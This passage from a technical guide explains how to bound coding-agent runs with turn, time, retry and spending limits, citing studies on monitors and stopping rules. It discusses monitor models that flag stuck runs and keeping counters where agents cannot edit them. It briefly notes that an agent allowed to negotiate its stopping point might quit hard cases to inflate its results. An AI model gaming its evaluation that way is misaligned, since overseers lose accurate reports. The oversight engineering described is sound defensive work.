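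If an agent can access paid services or live data, the detector should also monitor activity outside the code. Test results would not have helped catch the ledger agent, but its rate of more than four paid calls a second would have stood out within a minute, and so would a long series of failed corrections to one record.

A second model can look for subtler trouble, but it misses most of it. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and judge whether each run had already locked in. Given only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the runs that had, and given the task's main requirements as well, it caught 28.8%. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%. They made little difference for obstacles in the environment (38% without them, 42% with them), which are visible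 in the agent's behaviour anyway. A monitor should therefore have the specification or the approved plan to compare the work with.

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but half of the 600 runs failed. False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms with an agent that usually succeeds, so an alarm is a better reason to pause and check a run than to end it. The alarms also tended to come late, with fewer than 9% of failures flagged before lock-in. The monitor missed most of the stuck runs, so a harness also needs limits that apply even when there is no alarm.

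## How are turn limits, retry caps and spending caps built?

The simplest limit is a counter in the harness that ends the run at a fixed number, whether or not anything looks wrong. An agent loop with four such limits and a detector for repeated actions might look like this:

```
turns = 0; spent = 0; malformed = 0
start = now()
seen = []

loop:
  if turns >= 50:              stop("turn limit")
  if spent >= 5.00:            stop("spending cap")
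  if now() - start >= 1800:    stop("time limit")

  reply = call_model(record, timeout = seconds_left())
  turns = turns + 1
  spent = spent + price(reply)

  if reply is malformed:
    malformed = malformed + 1
    if malformed == 3:         stop("malformed replies")
    add reply and an error message to record
    continue
  malformed = 0

  if reply is a submission:    stop("submitted")

  result = run(reply.action, timeout = min(120, seconds_left()))
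  add reply and result to record
  add (reply.action, result) to seen
  if that pair occurs 4 times in the last 20 entries of seen:
    stop("repeated action")
```

The numbers are only examples. Each check catches a failure that the others would miss or notice much later.

The turn limit stops an agent that takes many cheap, quick and varied steps without making progress. At one cent and five seconds a turn, such a run would reach 360 turns before the 30-minute time limit stopped it, and it would still be under the spending cap. A turn limit also works where there is no price to count, such as when a company runs the model on its own machines.

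The loop also tracks spending because turns differ a lot in price. In the earlier example, 100 turns cost more than eight times as much without caching as with it, a difference that a turn limit alone can't account for. The total should include both the model and any paid services that the agent's tools use.

The time limit is for commands that never return. If the agent starts a web server, or a program that waits for someone to type a password, the agent takes no more turns and uses no more tokens, so the other counters stop rising. The loop also never gets back to the check at its top, so the harness has to pass the remaining time to the command as a timeout.

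A malformed reply is one that the harness can't parse as an action, such as the tool calls that DeepSeek-R1 wrote as ordinary text. No tool runs, so the repeated-action detector has nothing to compare, and without a separate cap the model could use all 50 turns this way. The count of malformed replies resets after a valid one because a model can often correct its format after receiving the error message.

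The last check looks for the same action with the same result, so it would catch the stuck expense-export agent described earlier but not one whose test results are changing. Before comparing results, the harness should remove details such as running times and temporary file names, which make identical failures look different. The check can also raise a false alarm if the agent polls a slow build every few seconds, so it's safer to warn the agent the first time and stop the run the second time.

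### Settings in use

Researchers often set several limits together. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had models write programs that compete in games such as poker and simulated tank battles. The models worked in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and had 30 turns and $1 to improve their programs before each round. Some models often ran out of turns, but they almost never reached the cost limit, since spending $1 in 30 turns takes an average of more than 3 cents a turn. The cost limit was there for unusual behaviour, such as a model copying whole files into its context.

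*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same harness for larger tasks. For each new requirement, the agent could run up to 120 commands and spend up to $5. It had two minutes per command and 40 minutes in total, and three malformed replies in a row ended the run. The total time limit is useful because 120 commands of two minutes each would take four hours. In both studies, the agent could see how much of its allowance it had used.

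Developers can't assume that a harness comes with limits like these. Claude Code's `--max-budget-usd` option caps spending in non-interactive runs (the kind a script starts), but the developer has to set it. OpenAI does not appear to publish a default turn limit for Codex. Ma and colleagues also tested OpenCode, an open-source agent with no built-in limit on steps or cost, so their 40-minute time limit was the only bound on its runs. Rombaut found limits on individual stages of some research agents. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes two newer harnesses, one from DeepSeek and one from Microsoft.

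| Harness | Built-in limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Optional spending cap for non-interactive runs |
| Codex | No published default turn limit |
| OpenCode | None on steps or cost |
| AutoCodeRover | 15 rounds of code search |
| Prometheus | 30 steps for its bug-fixing workflow, 150 for the part that reproduces the bug |
| DeepSeek's harness | Cap on rounds, but none yet on tokens, price or time |
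| Microsoft's Agent Framework | Cap on tool-use iterations per request, but no documented ceiling on tokens or time |

None of these limits is a default cap in dollars. DeepSeek's harness, released as a developer preview in August 2026, has a built-in retry loop that gives the same objective to one fresh agent after another. According to its documentation, the loop relies on the agent's own report that the work is complete, so if no agent reports success, only the cap on rounds stops the loop.

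### Why nested limits multiply

A retry loop starts attempts, each attempt takes many turns, and the code that calls the model often tries again after a network error. The limits on attempts, turns and tries multiply, so the total can be large even when each limit is sensible. With 20 attempts, 50 turns per attempt and 3 tries per model call, the worst case is 20 × 50 × 3 = 3,000 calls. At 10 cents a call, that costs $300 if the provider charges for failed tries.

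AutoCodeRover's limit of 15 search rounds can allow about a hundred model calls. In each round, one call chooses what to search for and a second puts that choice into a form the harness can read, with up to five retries. CodeClash limited each editing session to $1. Its main experiment had 1,680 tournaments, each with 15 rounds and two players, or 50,400 sessions in all, so the limit allowed a total bill of $50,400.

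Sub-agents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, multiply the total again if each has its own allowance. If the agent in the first example starts four sub-agents on every iteration, each with the same limits, the worst case rises from 3,000 calls to 15,000, or $1,500. If each sub-agent can start four more, the worst case reaches 63,000 calls, or $6,300.

The remedy is to have all the agents draw on a single balance. Extra sub-agents then use up the money faster but can't increase the total. A retry loop can also share one balance across sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, a non-interactive run of Claude Code can report its total cost and number of turns when it ends. A script can subtract that cost from the balance and pass the remainder to the next run as its cap. If a run crashes, it may report nothing, and the script should then assume that it spent the full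 amount of its cap.

Some harnesses combine a shared cap with smaller limits on each task. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) tested agents on chip-design tasks. Each task had its own budget of tokens, time and tool calls, and the whole campaign had a default spending cap of $300. The first campaign cost $51.08, so the shared cap was a precaution against faults.

### Calculating the worst case before a run

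The multiplication above gives the worst case if each level only starts work on the level below. The worst case is harder to find when a later task can reopen an earlier one. Suppose one agent writes the expense export and another adds the button. If the second agent finds that the export function returns the wrong columns, the harness may reopen the first task and reset its attempt counter.

*Bounded Loops* gives a formula for this case. Each task has a maximum number of attempts, written *m*, and the whole job may have at most *R* rounds of repair, in which the harness reopens a finished task and everything that depends on it. The total number of attempts is then at most

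(*R* + 1) × (the sum of *m* over all tasks).

With three tasks limited to 10, 5 and 5 attempts and two repair rounds, a run can make at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. These numbers are in a settings file called a manifest, so a person can calculate the worst case before authorising the run.

The proof that the job must stop uses two numbers, the repair rounds still available and the attempts left in the current round. Every attempt reduces the number of attempts left. A repair can increase that number, but it always reduces the number of repair rounds available, which nothing can increase. The harness can therefore start at most *R* repair rounds after the original round, and each round has a limited number of attempts.

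The proof works only if the whole job shares one repair allowance. If each task had its own, and reopening a task restored it, two tasks could keep reopening each other forever without running out of repairs. The proof also assumes that every attempt and every check eventually ends, so a limit on attempts needs timeouts too. It doesn't cover time spent waiting for a person's approval.

Bhardwaj and colleagues checked the arithmetic with a scripted worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt. With a cap of ten attempts, the number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine cases, and runs with more than ten faulty records stopped at exactly ten. They also tested a no-progress limit of three, which ends a run after three consecutive attempts that change nothing. A worker that never made progress stopped after three attempts, and one that got stuck after four useful attempts stopped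 after seven in total. In general, if the last useful attempt is number *j* and the no-progress limit is *w*, the run ends after at most *w* + *j* attempts or at the cap, whichever comes first.

These tests show that the counters work, but not that the limits suit real agents. The formula counts attempts, so it gives a dollar figure only if each attempt has a spending cap. Sixty attempts capped at $2 each could cost $120, plus any overspending before the harness detects that an attempt has reached its cap.

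### When a cap overshoots

The loop at the start of this section adds up the cost after each call and checks the total before the next one. If the agent has spent $4.99 of its $5, the harness still makes another call, whatever it costs. Ozmen reports the same gap in Claude Code's cap in *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*. Ozmen set a cap of 5 cents and asked for a 5,000-word essay. The model finished the essay before the harness checked the budget, and the bill was 15.2 cents.

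That is three times the cap but only 10 cents too much. A single agent can overspend by no more than the cost of one turn, including any paid services its tools use, so overshoot matters most when the cap is small or a turn is expensive. Agents that run at the same time can overspend by more. If 20 sub-agents check a shared balance before any has paid, the total can exceed the cap by the cost of nearly 20 calls.

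A stricter harness reserves the most a call could cost before making it. Suppose the record is 100,000 tokens long, the reply can be up to 8,000 tokens, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The call can cost at most 42 cents, with 30 cents for input and 12 cents for output. If the shared balance covers that amount, the harness deducts it, makes the call, and then returns the unused part. Otherwise, it blocks the call.

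This method needs a limit on the length of each reply, and a low limit can cut off the answer. In a separate part of GateTruth, models had to write a chip design in one reply. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-5 returned no usable code on 22 of 60 tasks, because its reasoning counted towards the limit. With 16,384 tokens, it had no such failures and solved 43 tasks, up from 28. Between the two tests, Bhadra also improved the program that reads the replies, so the higher limit may not explain the whole gain.

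Time limits overshoot in the same way if the harness checks the clock only between calls. Bhadra's harness does this, so a long model call or tool run can exceed the budget before the harness checks the clock again. A timeout inside the call prevents most of the overshoot, but some can be justified. The harness in *Bounded Loops* never interrupts the final check of the work, because a half-finished test suite can't show whether the work passes. A run can therefore last as long as its declared limit plus the time allowed for that check. In the released version the two are equal by default, so a run with a declared limit of one hour could take two.

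### A limit that nothing enforced

Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered the problem with time limits in their own system, after proving their results. All 69 ready-made loops in their catalogue declared a time limit. The harness checked that the number was valid, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards, but checked the elapsed time against it only before each attempt. One loop with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. It was finally stopped by a default timeout in another part of the program that was not listed in the loop's settings.

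Because of the fault, nobody had noticed that the time limits were also too short for real agents. In 65 of the loops, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds per attempt. The problem hadn't shown up in tests either, because they used a demonstration worker that needed about 0.4 seconds. When the researchers timed 31 turns by real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds and the longest took 270.6. If they had enforced the old limits, every loop with a real agent would have stopped during its first attempt.

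They moved the check inside the attempt and now allow 90 seconds per attempt, plus a reserve for winding down. Three-quarters of the measured turns finished within 72.5 seconds, which they rounded up to 90. They did not base the limit on the slowest turn because a limit that long would never stop a run before the cap on attempts did.

The no-progress limit had also stopped working. It compared the files with a copy made at the start of the run and never updated that copy, so after the first edit every attempt counted as progress.

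For each limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If no test fails, the limit exists in name only. A developer could test the loop at the start of this section with a fake model that never submits, then with others that report very high prices, run a command that never returns, write nonsense or repeat themselves. Each run should end for the expected reason. These tests cost almost nothing because they don't need a real model, and they exercise the limits that an ordinary successful run never reaches.

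### Who holds the counter

The harness has to enforce the limit because an agent told to "stop after 20 attempts" may lose count, or lose the instruction when the harness shortens its context. An agent that could negotiate when to stop might also give up early on hard cases to improve its overall results, according to *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The agent built for that paper repairs kernels, which are small programs that run on AI chips, and its harness decides when to stop and whether a repair is acceptable.

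The counter should also be stored where the agent can't edit it, which rules out an ordinary file in the project. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the record of attempts outside the agent's working folder. Their harness also counts repair rounds from that record instead of from memory, so a crash and restart doesn't reset the count. When they removed this safeguard, the test for it never finished, because each restart gave the run a new allowance of repair rounds. Sun and colleagues keep their counters in a permanent log for the same reason. A retry loop needs this protection more than most programs because its purpose is to start the agent again.

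### What to do at the limit

When an agent reaches its limit, the simplest response is to discard its work and restore the original code. This keeps half-finished edits from reaching anyone and suits jobs that are easy to repeat, but it throws away correct work that needed only one more turn.

When an agent reaches its limit, benchmarks usually evaluate its work as it stands. CodeClash plays the next round with whatever code exists at that point. Its prompt includes a warning not to run out of turns while editing the game logic, since a program that doesn't run loses the round. Ma and colleagues grade whatever file is in the required place, and the agent fails every test if there is no file.

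A harness that can score each version of the work can submit the best one, which may not be the latest. Sun and colleagues save the best-scoring kernel after each check and go back to it if two attempts in a row fail to beat it. Little harm is then done if an agent spoils a nearly correct program in its last few turns. The method requires a score that measures partial success, and in an ordinary codebase the number of passing tests is only a rough substitute.

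Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of a run's original limit for writing a handover note, so that the next run has a record of what this one learned. With a 30-minute limit and a three-minute reserve, the agent would have to stop working after 27 minutes and use the rest to write the note. The harness could instead extend the run by one turn, but the run would then exceed 30 minutes by however long that turn took. If writing the note fails, the run still ends in the same way. They allow no handover when a person presses the emergency stop, because that person wants the agent to stop immediately.

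Handing the work to a person makes most sense when the agent is stuck, since more turns are then unlikely to help and a list of failed approaches is useful. The harness should attach the reason for stopping, along with the latest test results so that the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Someone who sees "spending cap" can decide whether the task is worth more money, while someone who sees "malformed replies" should look for a fault in the model or the harness.

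### Hard bounds and adaptive stopping

A fixed limit treats improving runs and stuck runs the same way. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish them by putting adaptive rules inside hard bounds. These bounds are a time limit, 240 turns per session, 600 turns per task and five rounds of repair, of which at most three can be for build errors. Sun and colleagues count turns instead of money so that the bounds stay the same when they change models.

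The adaptive rules could end a run early, for example if the agent alternated between the same failed states or kept trying the same kind of fix without improvement. Each task began with only 480 of its 600 turns. The harness released the other 120 only if the agent had produced a new best version or passed 90% of the cases in the full test suite.

Sun and colleagues reran the 27 repair tasks with only the hard bounds to test whether the adaptive rules helped.

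| | With adaptive rules | Hard bounds only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 18 of 27 | 18 of 27 |
| Long failed runs | 4 | 3 |
| Average tokens per task, including cached text | 19.0 million | 13.6 million |

Runs without the rules used 28% fewer tokens, even though the rules were meant to save them. With only 27 tasks and one run of each, that difference could be chance, and it doesn't show that adaptive stopping wastes money. Still, sensible-looking rules can fail to produce a visible benefit, as they did here. Sun and colleagues removed all the rules together, so a harmful rule may have offset a useful one. There were also only a few long failures for the rules to prevent.

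The researchers did not test the agent without the hard bounds, because it might never have stopped. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that 240 or 600 is a good number, and the researchers say their thresholds need calibrating. It makes sense for developers building a new harness to start with hard bounds, which are simple and easy to test, and to add adaptive rules only if they save something on their own tasks.

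### Caps at the provider

All the limits so far are part of the harness, so they can contain bugs, and they don't cover a service that the agent sets up and leaves running. The company that sells the model or the cloud computing can set a limit outside the harness. This can be a cap, which cuts off the service, or an alert, which sends a message but lets the charges continue. An alert can come too late, as it probably would have for the accounting agent described earlier.

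The developer and writer Simon Willison argues that pay-by-usage services should have spending caps on by default. In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026), he reasons that coding agents make it much easier to create programs that cost money to run, including for people with little experience of cloud bills. Someone who gets a warning email at midnight may wake up to hundreds or thousands of dollars in further charges. Willison would let customers remove the cap, but only by ticking a prominent box that makes them responsible for the charges.

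Some cloud companies have started to offer spending caps. In July 2026, Google Cloud introduced monthly caps on specific services within a project. In September, Amazon Web Services announced a monthly spending limit that pauses a project for the rest of the month, at first for a limited number of customers. In both cases the customer sets the cap, so these are not yet the defaults that Willison wants.

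A monthly cap is too coarse to replace the limits in the harness. A runaway attempt on the first day can spend an entire $500 cap, leaving nothing for the rest of the month. The provider also can't cut off a service until it has added up the usage, and a spending cap doesn't prevent cheap but harmful actions, such as deleting a database.

One objection to spending caps is that businesses don't want their applications to return errors when they exceed a budget. Willison replies that he expects most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He offers no survey to support this, and a shop that goes offline on its busiest day could lose more than that in sales. The objection is much weaker for a coding agent, because cutting it off usually just delays development work. If the agent has a separate account or project from the live application, the developer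 can cap its spending without risk of shutting out customers.

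## What do limits cost in lost solutions, and where should they be set?

A turn limit stops runaway attempts but also ends some runs that would have succeeded. A limit far above the length of an ordinary run loses almost no solutions, but it saves money only when something goes badly wrong. In *Partial Routing* (2026), for example, the main agent could take up to 300 steps on a task, and none of its runs on the final test tasks reached that limit. Setting the limit close to the ordinary length saves money routinely but leaves some tasks unsolved.

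### The turn-control experiment

Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, measured this trade-off on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used an open-source harness called Trae Agent to run Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1, all 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. They first ran each model without a limit, then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of turns its runs had taken. The limits were 44, 52 and 64 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet, about 39, 50 and 66 for GPT 4.1, and about 19, 29 and 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

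In two more settings, the agent started with a lower limit and got one extension, to the next percentile, if it ran out of turns. Whenever there was a limit, the harness showed the agent after every turn how many turns it had left.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% solved, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
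| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |

Gao and Peng recommend setting the limit at the 75th percentile. At that limit, costs fell by 24% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 38% for GPT 4.1 and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4 Sonnet solved four fewer tasks and GPT 4.1 solved five fewer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two more. Costs fell by a larger percentage than turns did because late turns are the most expensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 28% fewer turns and read 65% fewer input tokens.

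The tightest limit eliminated many more solutions. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1 lost about a fifth of theirs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half and submitted nothing on 63 of the 100 tasks.

Tight limits may also have cost more than the table shows. An agent that produced no code change was supposed to get up to three attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, three full attempts of 19 turns on each of those 63 tasks would take 3,591 turns, but the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749. If the repeat attempts happened, the totals seem to leave them out.

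### The price of one more solution

The average cost per solved task is a poor guide to where to set the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.97 per solution with the limit at the 25th percentile and $1.99 at the 75th, so the two limits look equally good by this measure, but the model solved 26 tasks at the lower limit and 65 at the higher one. The cost of each additional solution as the limit rises is a more useful measure.

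| Change in the limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th to 50th percentile | 3 more for $71 ($24 each) | 26 more for $31 ($1.20 each) | 8 more for $43 ($5.40 each) |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 8 more for $63 ($7.85 each) | 13 more for $47 ($3.60 each) | No more for $35 |
| 75th percentile to no limit | 4 more for $138 ($35 each) | 2 fewer for $278 | 5 more for $124 ($25 each) |

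Under the 75th-percentile limit, Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions cost an average of $6.30. Removing the limit produced four more solutions at about $35 each, more than five times that average. That can still be a good price if a developer who costs $80 an hour would need half an hour to fix each bug, since the agent would replace $40 of work. It is probably too much for a hobbyist who can leave the bug unfixed.

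Gao and Peng ran each setting once, so much of this could be chance. Srinivasan and colleagues found that outcomes on the same task tend to agree, so comparing settings on the same 100 tasks is more precise than comparing them on different ones. But even with a correlation of 0.75, which is within the range they found, the margin of error on a difference is about six points either way. The four extra solutions could therefore reflect a true gain of ten, at $14 each, or no gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two-point improvement under the limit is no evidence that limits make an agent better. The losses at the 25th percentile, however, are much too large to be chance.

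The prices also overstate what most developers would pay, because Gao and Peng switched off prefix caching. In the best case for caching, with every input token at a tenth of the price, the four extra solutions would have cost about $4.40 each, still nearly five times the average of 92 cents for a solution under the limit.

### Telling the agent how many turns remain

Gao and Peng estimate that the limits would have done far more harm if the agents had not known about them. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved with reminders, then the estimate without them:

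| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 60%, 24% | 26%, 20% | 49%, 24% |
| 50th percentile | 63%, 46% | 52%, 39% | 57%, 40% |
| 75th percentile | 71%, 63% | 65%, 54% | 57%, 54% |

They calculated the second figures from the unlimited runs, without running the agents again, by counting a solution as a failure if it had taken more turns than the limit. This suits their harness, which saves the code only when the agent calls a tool to say it has finished. A reminder obviously helps in that case, because the agent then knows when to submit.

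A harness would lose fewer solutions if it kept the files as they are at the cut-off. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) ran the official tests on the code after every step, without showing the agent the results. In successful runs by the paper's two main models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the code was first correct. The medians for two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, were 54% and 36%. Qwen3-Coder typically had a correct fix by step 30 and stopped at step 48. With a limit of 40 steps, such a run would fail if the harness discarded the files and succeed if it kept them. Part of Claude 4 Sonnet's 36-point gap at the tightest limit therefore comes from throwing away unsubmitted code.

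Agents spend most of those later steps running tests and rereading code. Some of this checking is necessary because they can't tell when the code first becomes correct. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

Reminders can include more than a count. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) states how many tokens the agent has left and how many its last step used, and has the agent commit to a number of tokens for the next step. *BAGEN* (2026) asks the model partway through a run whether it can finish within the budget and, if so, how many more tokens it needs.

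Gao and Peng argue that reminders also make agents work better, citing a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, that stopped it from rebuilding a `String` object from its own parts. Under the 75th-percentile limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro traced the bug to the code for creating a `String`, which mishandled an argument that was already a `String`. It added one check, wrote a test for the bug, ran the module's other tests and finished in 35 turns.

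Without a limit, the same model got a vaguer error message when it reproduced the bug. It found that the object's list of arguments was empty but didn't investigate why. It repeatedly rewrote the code that creates the object, and each change caused a new error that it had to fix. It edited unrelated files, undid its own changes, tried them again, and submitted a wrong fix after 82 turns.

The limit was about 45 turns, so it never cut off the successful run. If it helped, it did so because the reminders discouraged the agent from wandering. But Gao and Peng chose this task because the two runs had ended differently, and a single pair of runs can differ by luck. When they repeated each setting ten times, the agent solved the task eight times with the limit and four times without it. If the limit had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six.

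### Why an extension saves money

An agent that started at a lower limit and could get an extension cost 6% to 24% less than one that had the higher limit from the start. Gao and Peng's summary gives 12% to 24%, which leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro's smaller saving between the 25th and 50th percentiles. The agent that could get an extension solved between one fewer and three more tasks, a difference well within chance.

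An agent that finishes in 30 turns costs the same whether its limit is 44 or 52. Contrary to Gao and Peng's explanation, then, a high fixed limit does not in itself waste turns on easy tasks. Any saving must come from the agent working differently when the reminder shows a smaller number.

The second case fits this explanation. On a Django task, Claude 4 Sonnet with a fixed limit of 64 turns used more than 30 of them writing and debugging a script to test 15 classes at once, and ran out before submitting anything. When it started with 52 turns and got a 12-turn extension, it changed the classes one at a time and used the extension for the final tests. In ten repeats of each setting, it succeeded four times with the extension and twice with the fixed limit, but that is too few runs to show a difference.

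Another weakness is that the percentiles came from the same 100 tasks that Gao and Peng used to test the limits, whereas a developer has to set a limit before seeing the tasks. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, test the extension from the 25th to the 50th percentile more fairly. They took the percentiles from a separate set, SWE-bench Lite, and applied them to all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table compares the results with those of their own method, EET, which the next part explains. All changes are relative to the same agent without either method.

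| Agent and model | Extension: solve rate | Extension: cost | EET: solve rate | EET: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | −13.0 points | −50.5% | +1.0 | −19.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −11.0 | −41.6% | +0.6 | −19.3% |
| Trae Agent, GPT-5 mini | −10.0 | −34.6% | 0.0 | −28.2% |
| Trae Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −8.8 | −38.7% | −0.2 | −36.7% |

The losses are a little larger than the 5 to 11 points in Gao and Peng's experiment. The savings were also too small to justify them, because these models are cheap. With mini-SWE-agent and GPT-5 mini, the extension lost 65 solutions to save about $8, or 12 cents per lost solution. The best of the four cases saved $1.50 per lost solution, which almost anyone who wants a bug fixed would pay. Guo and colleagues did not retest the 75th-percentile limit that Gao and Peng recommend.

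### Stopping on confidence

EET (experience-driven early termination) ends a run when the agent seems likely to have succeeded. It first builds a library of tasks the agent has solved, each with a short description, the main steps and an assessment of the fix. For a new task, it gives the agent the library entry for the most similar solved task. After each code edit or test run, the agent rates its confidence in the fix from 0 to 100, and the harness ends the run if the rating is above 90.

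For agents that choose among several candidate fixes, such as Agentless, EET stops requesting more candidates when the rating is above 90 or below 40. A rating below 40 suggests the task is hopeless.

Across six combinations of agent and model, EET cut costs by 19% to 55%. The solve rate fell by at most 0.2 points, and with Agentless it rose by 7 to 8 points. Guo and colleagues tested early stopping and the use of past tasks separately on Trae Agent with GPT-5 mini. Early stopping without the past tasks cut costs by 58.9% but lowered the solve rate by 10.4 points. Using the past tasks without early stopping raised costs by 3.1% and barely changed the solve rate. The savings therefore come from early stopping, while the past tasks keep the agent from stopping too soon.

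The ratings are informative but far from perfect. For Agentless and Trae Agent, fixes rated above 90 passed 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the agent and model, while fixes rated below 40 still passed 9% to 14% of the time. The threshold also greatly affects how many tasks are solved. On 100 trial tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 24% with a threshold of 90, the same as without early stopping, but 20% at 85 and 12% at 80. The threshold of 90 saved only 6 cents out of $3.16.

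Guo and colleagues report that EET stopped early on 9% to 14% of tasks. That rate probably doesn't count every early stop, because they also report that Agentless wrote an average of only 2.0 to 2.7 candidates instead of 4. Their cost figures also leave out the cost of building the library. For mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, the library cost $7.10 to build and EET saved $3.11 over 500 tasks, so it would take more than 1,100 tasks to break even. For Trae Agent with the same model, it would take about 250.

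### Checking before stopping

*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats an unusually long run as a reason to look at it more closely. In 60 trial runs, the 10 failures accounted for 32% of the spending. But 36 of the 50 successful runs also repeated an earlier error, so stopping every run that repeats an error would end most of the successful ones.

TokenEconomizer sets a turn budget for each repository by taking the 90th percentile of the turns in past successful runs and multiplying it by 1.25. If nine out of ten successes took 40 turns or fewer, the budget is 50. It then handles a suspicious run in stages:

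1. A simple rule watches for repeated errors, a high density of errors, or a run that has passed its budget.
2. If the rule finds one of these, a model reads a summary of the agent's recent commands, edits and errors, and judges whether the agent is stuck.
3. If the model is at least 70% confident that the agent is stuck, the harness describes the pattern to the agent and suggests trying something different.
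4. If the pattern returns and the model again judges the agent to be stuck, the harness ends the run.
5. At 2.5 times the budget, the harness ends the run without asking the model, but only if the agent has edited heavily, produced at least six error outputs and kept repeating the same errors.

On one Sphinx task, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test. After the TokenEconomizer harness flagged this, the agent tested its change and solved the task in 31 turns, compared with 42 without the intervention. On an xarray task, the harness ended a run after 25 turns. Without the harness, the agent failed the same task after 32 turns.

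Li and colleagues tested TokenEconomizer on 277 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, using models from 2026. Costs fell by 18% to 31%. The solve rate rose slightly in four of the five combinations of agent and model and fell by one percentage point in the other. Most of the saving came from features other than the stopping rules. TokenEconomizer also hides tools that the agent doesn't use and gives it short facts about the repository, such as how to run the tests. In Claude Code, the stopping rules alone saved 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, while hiding unused tools saved 13.2% and 17.7%.

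Watching a run costs money too. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a break-even rule. Let *g* be the share of the running cost that early stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running cost, and *r* the share of successful runs that it ends by mistake. The cost per solution changes by a factor of

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

which is below 1 only if *g* > *m* + *r*. When Claude Opus 5 monitored runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it avoided 16.0% of the running cost but added 44.9% in monitoring, so each solution cost about a third more. In another test, 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44, and having GPT-5.6 Sol monitor them cost $33.20. Liang and colleagues' own monitor, a set of small models trained on past runs, did the same job for 44 cents. It cut the cost per solution by 4.5% and ended 1% of the successful runs.

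The rule also applies to a plain turn limit, for which *m* is zero. Like any average cost per solution, it leaves out the value of the solutions that are lost. Claude 4 Sonnet's 25th-percentile limit passes easily, with *g* at 47% and *r* at 20%, even though it lost 15 solutions.

### Why each new model needs its own limit

Models differ greatly in how many turns they take on the same work. In mini-SWE-agent, Guo and colleagues counted an average of 13 model calls per solved task for GPT-5 mini and 62 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A limit of 40 calls would rarely affect GPT-5 mini but would cut off most of DeepSeek-V3.2's successful runs. *SWE-Lego* found that raising the limit for a small, 8-billion-parameter model kept reducing the number of cut-off runs until about 140 turns. A newer model doesn't always need fewer turns than an older one, so developers can't just guess how to adjust the limit when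 they switch.

How much a cap lowers the solve rate also depends on the harness. With Qwen3.5, Srinivasan and colleagues recorded solve rates of 47% in SWE-agent and 33% in OpenHands without a cap. With a cap of 75,000 tokens, the rates were 29% and 27%. The capped and uncapped figures cover somewhat different tasks, but the cap clearly hurt SWE-agent more and removed most of its lead. A developer who compared the two harnesses only under that cap would conclude they were about equally good.

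A limit that works on one kind of task can fail on another, even with the same model and harness. Liang and colleagues set their monitor's threshold once for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the monitor ended 1% of the successful runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro. Successful runs on SWE-bench Pro were slightly longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and they may also have looked more like failures. In Li and colleagues' trial runs, failures in the Matplotlib repository averaged 45 turns and successes averaged 20, so a limit could separate them fairly well. In Sphinx, failures averaged 36 turns and successes 31, so no limit would have worked.

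### Setting a limit from your own logs

A developer can find a suitable limit by replaying past runs on paper:

1. Choose one model, one harness and one kind of work, and set a generous limit that only a runaway attempt would reach. Collect at least 100 runs, and preferably several hundred.
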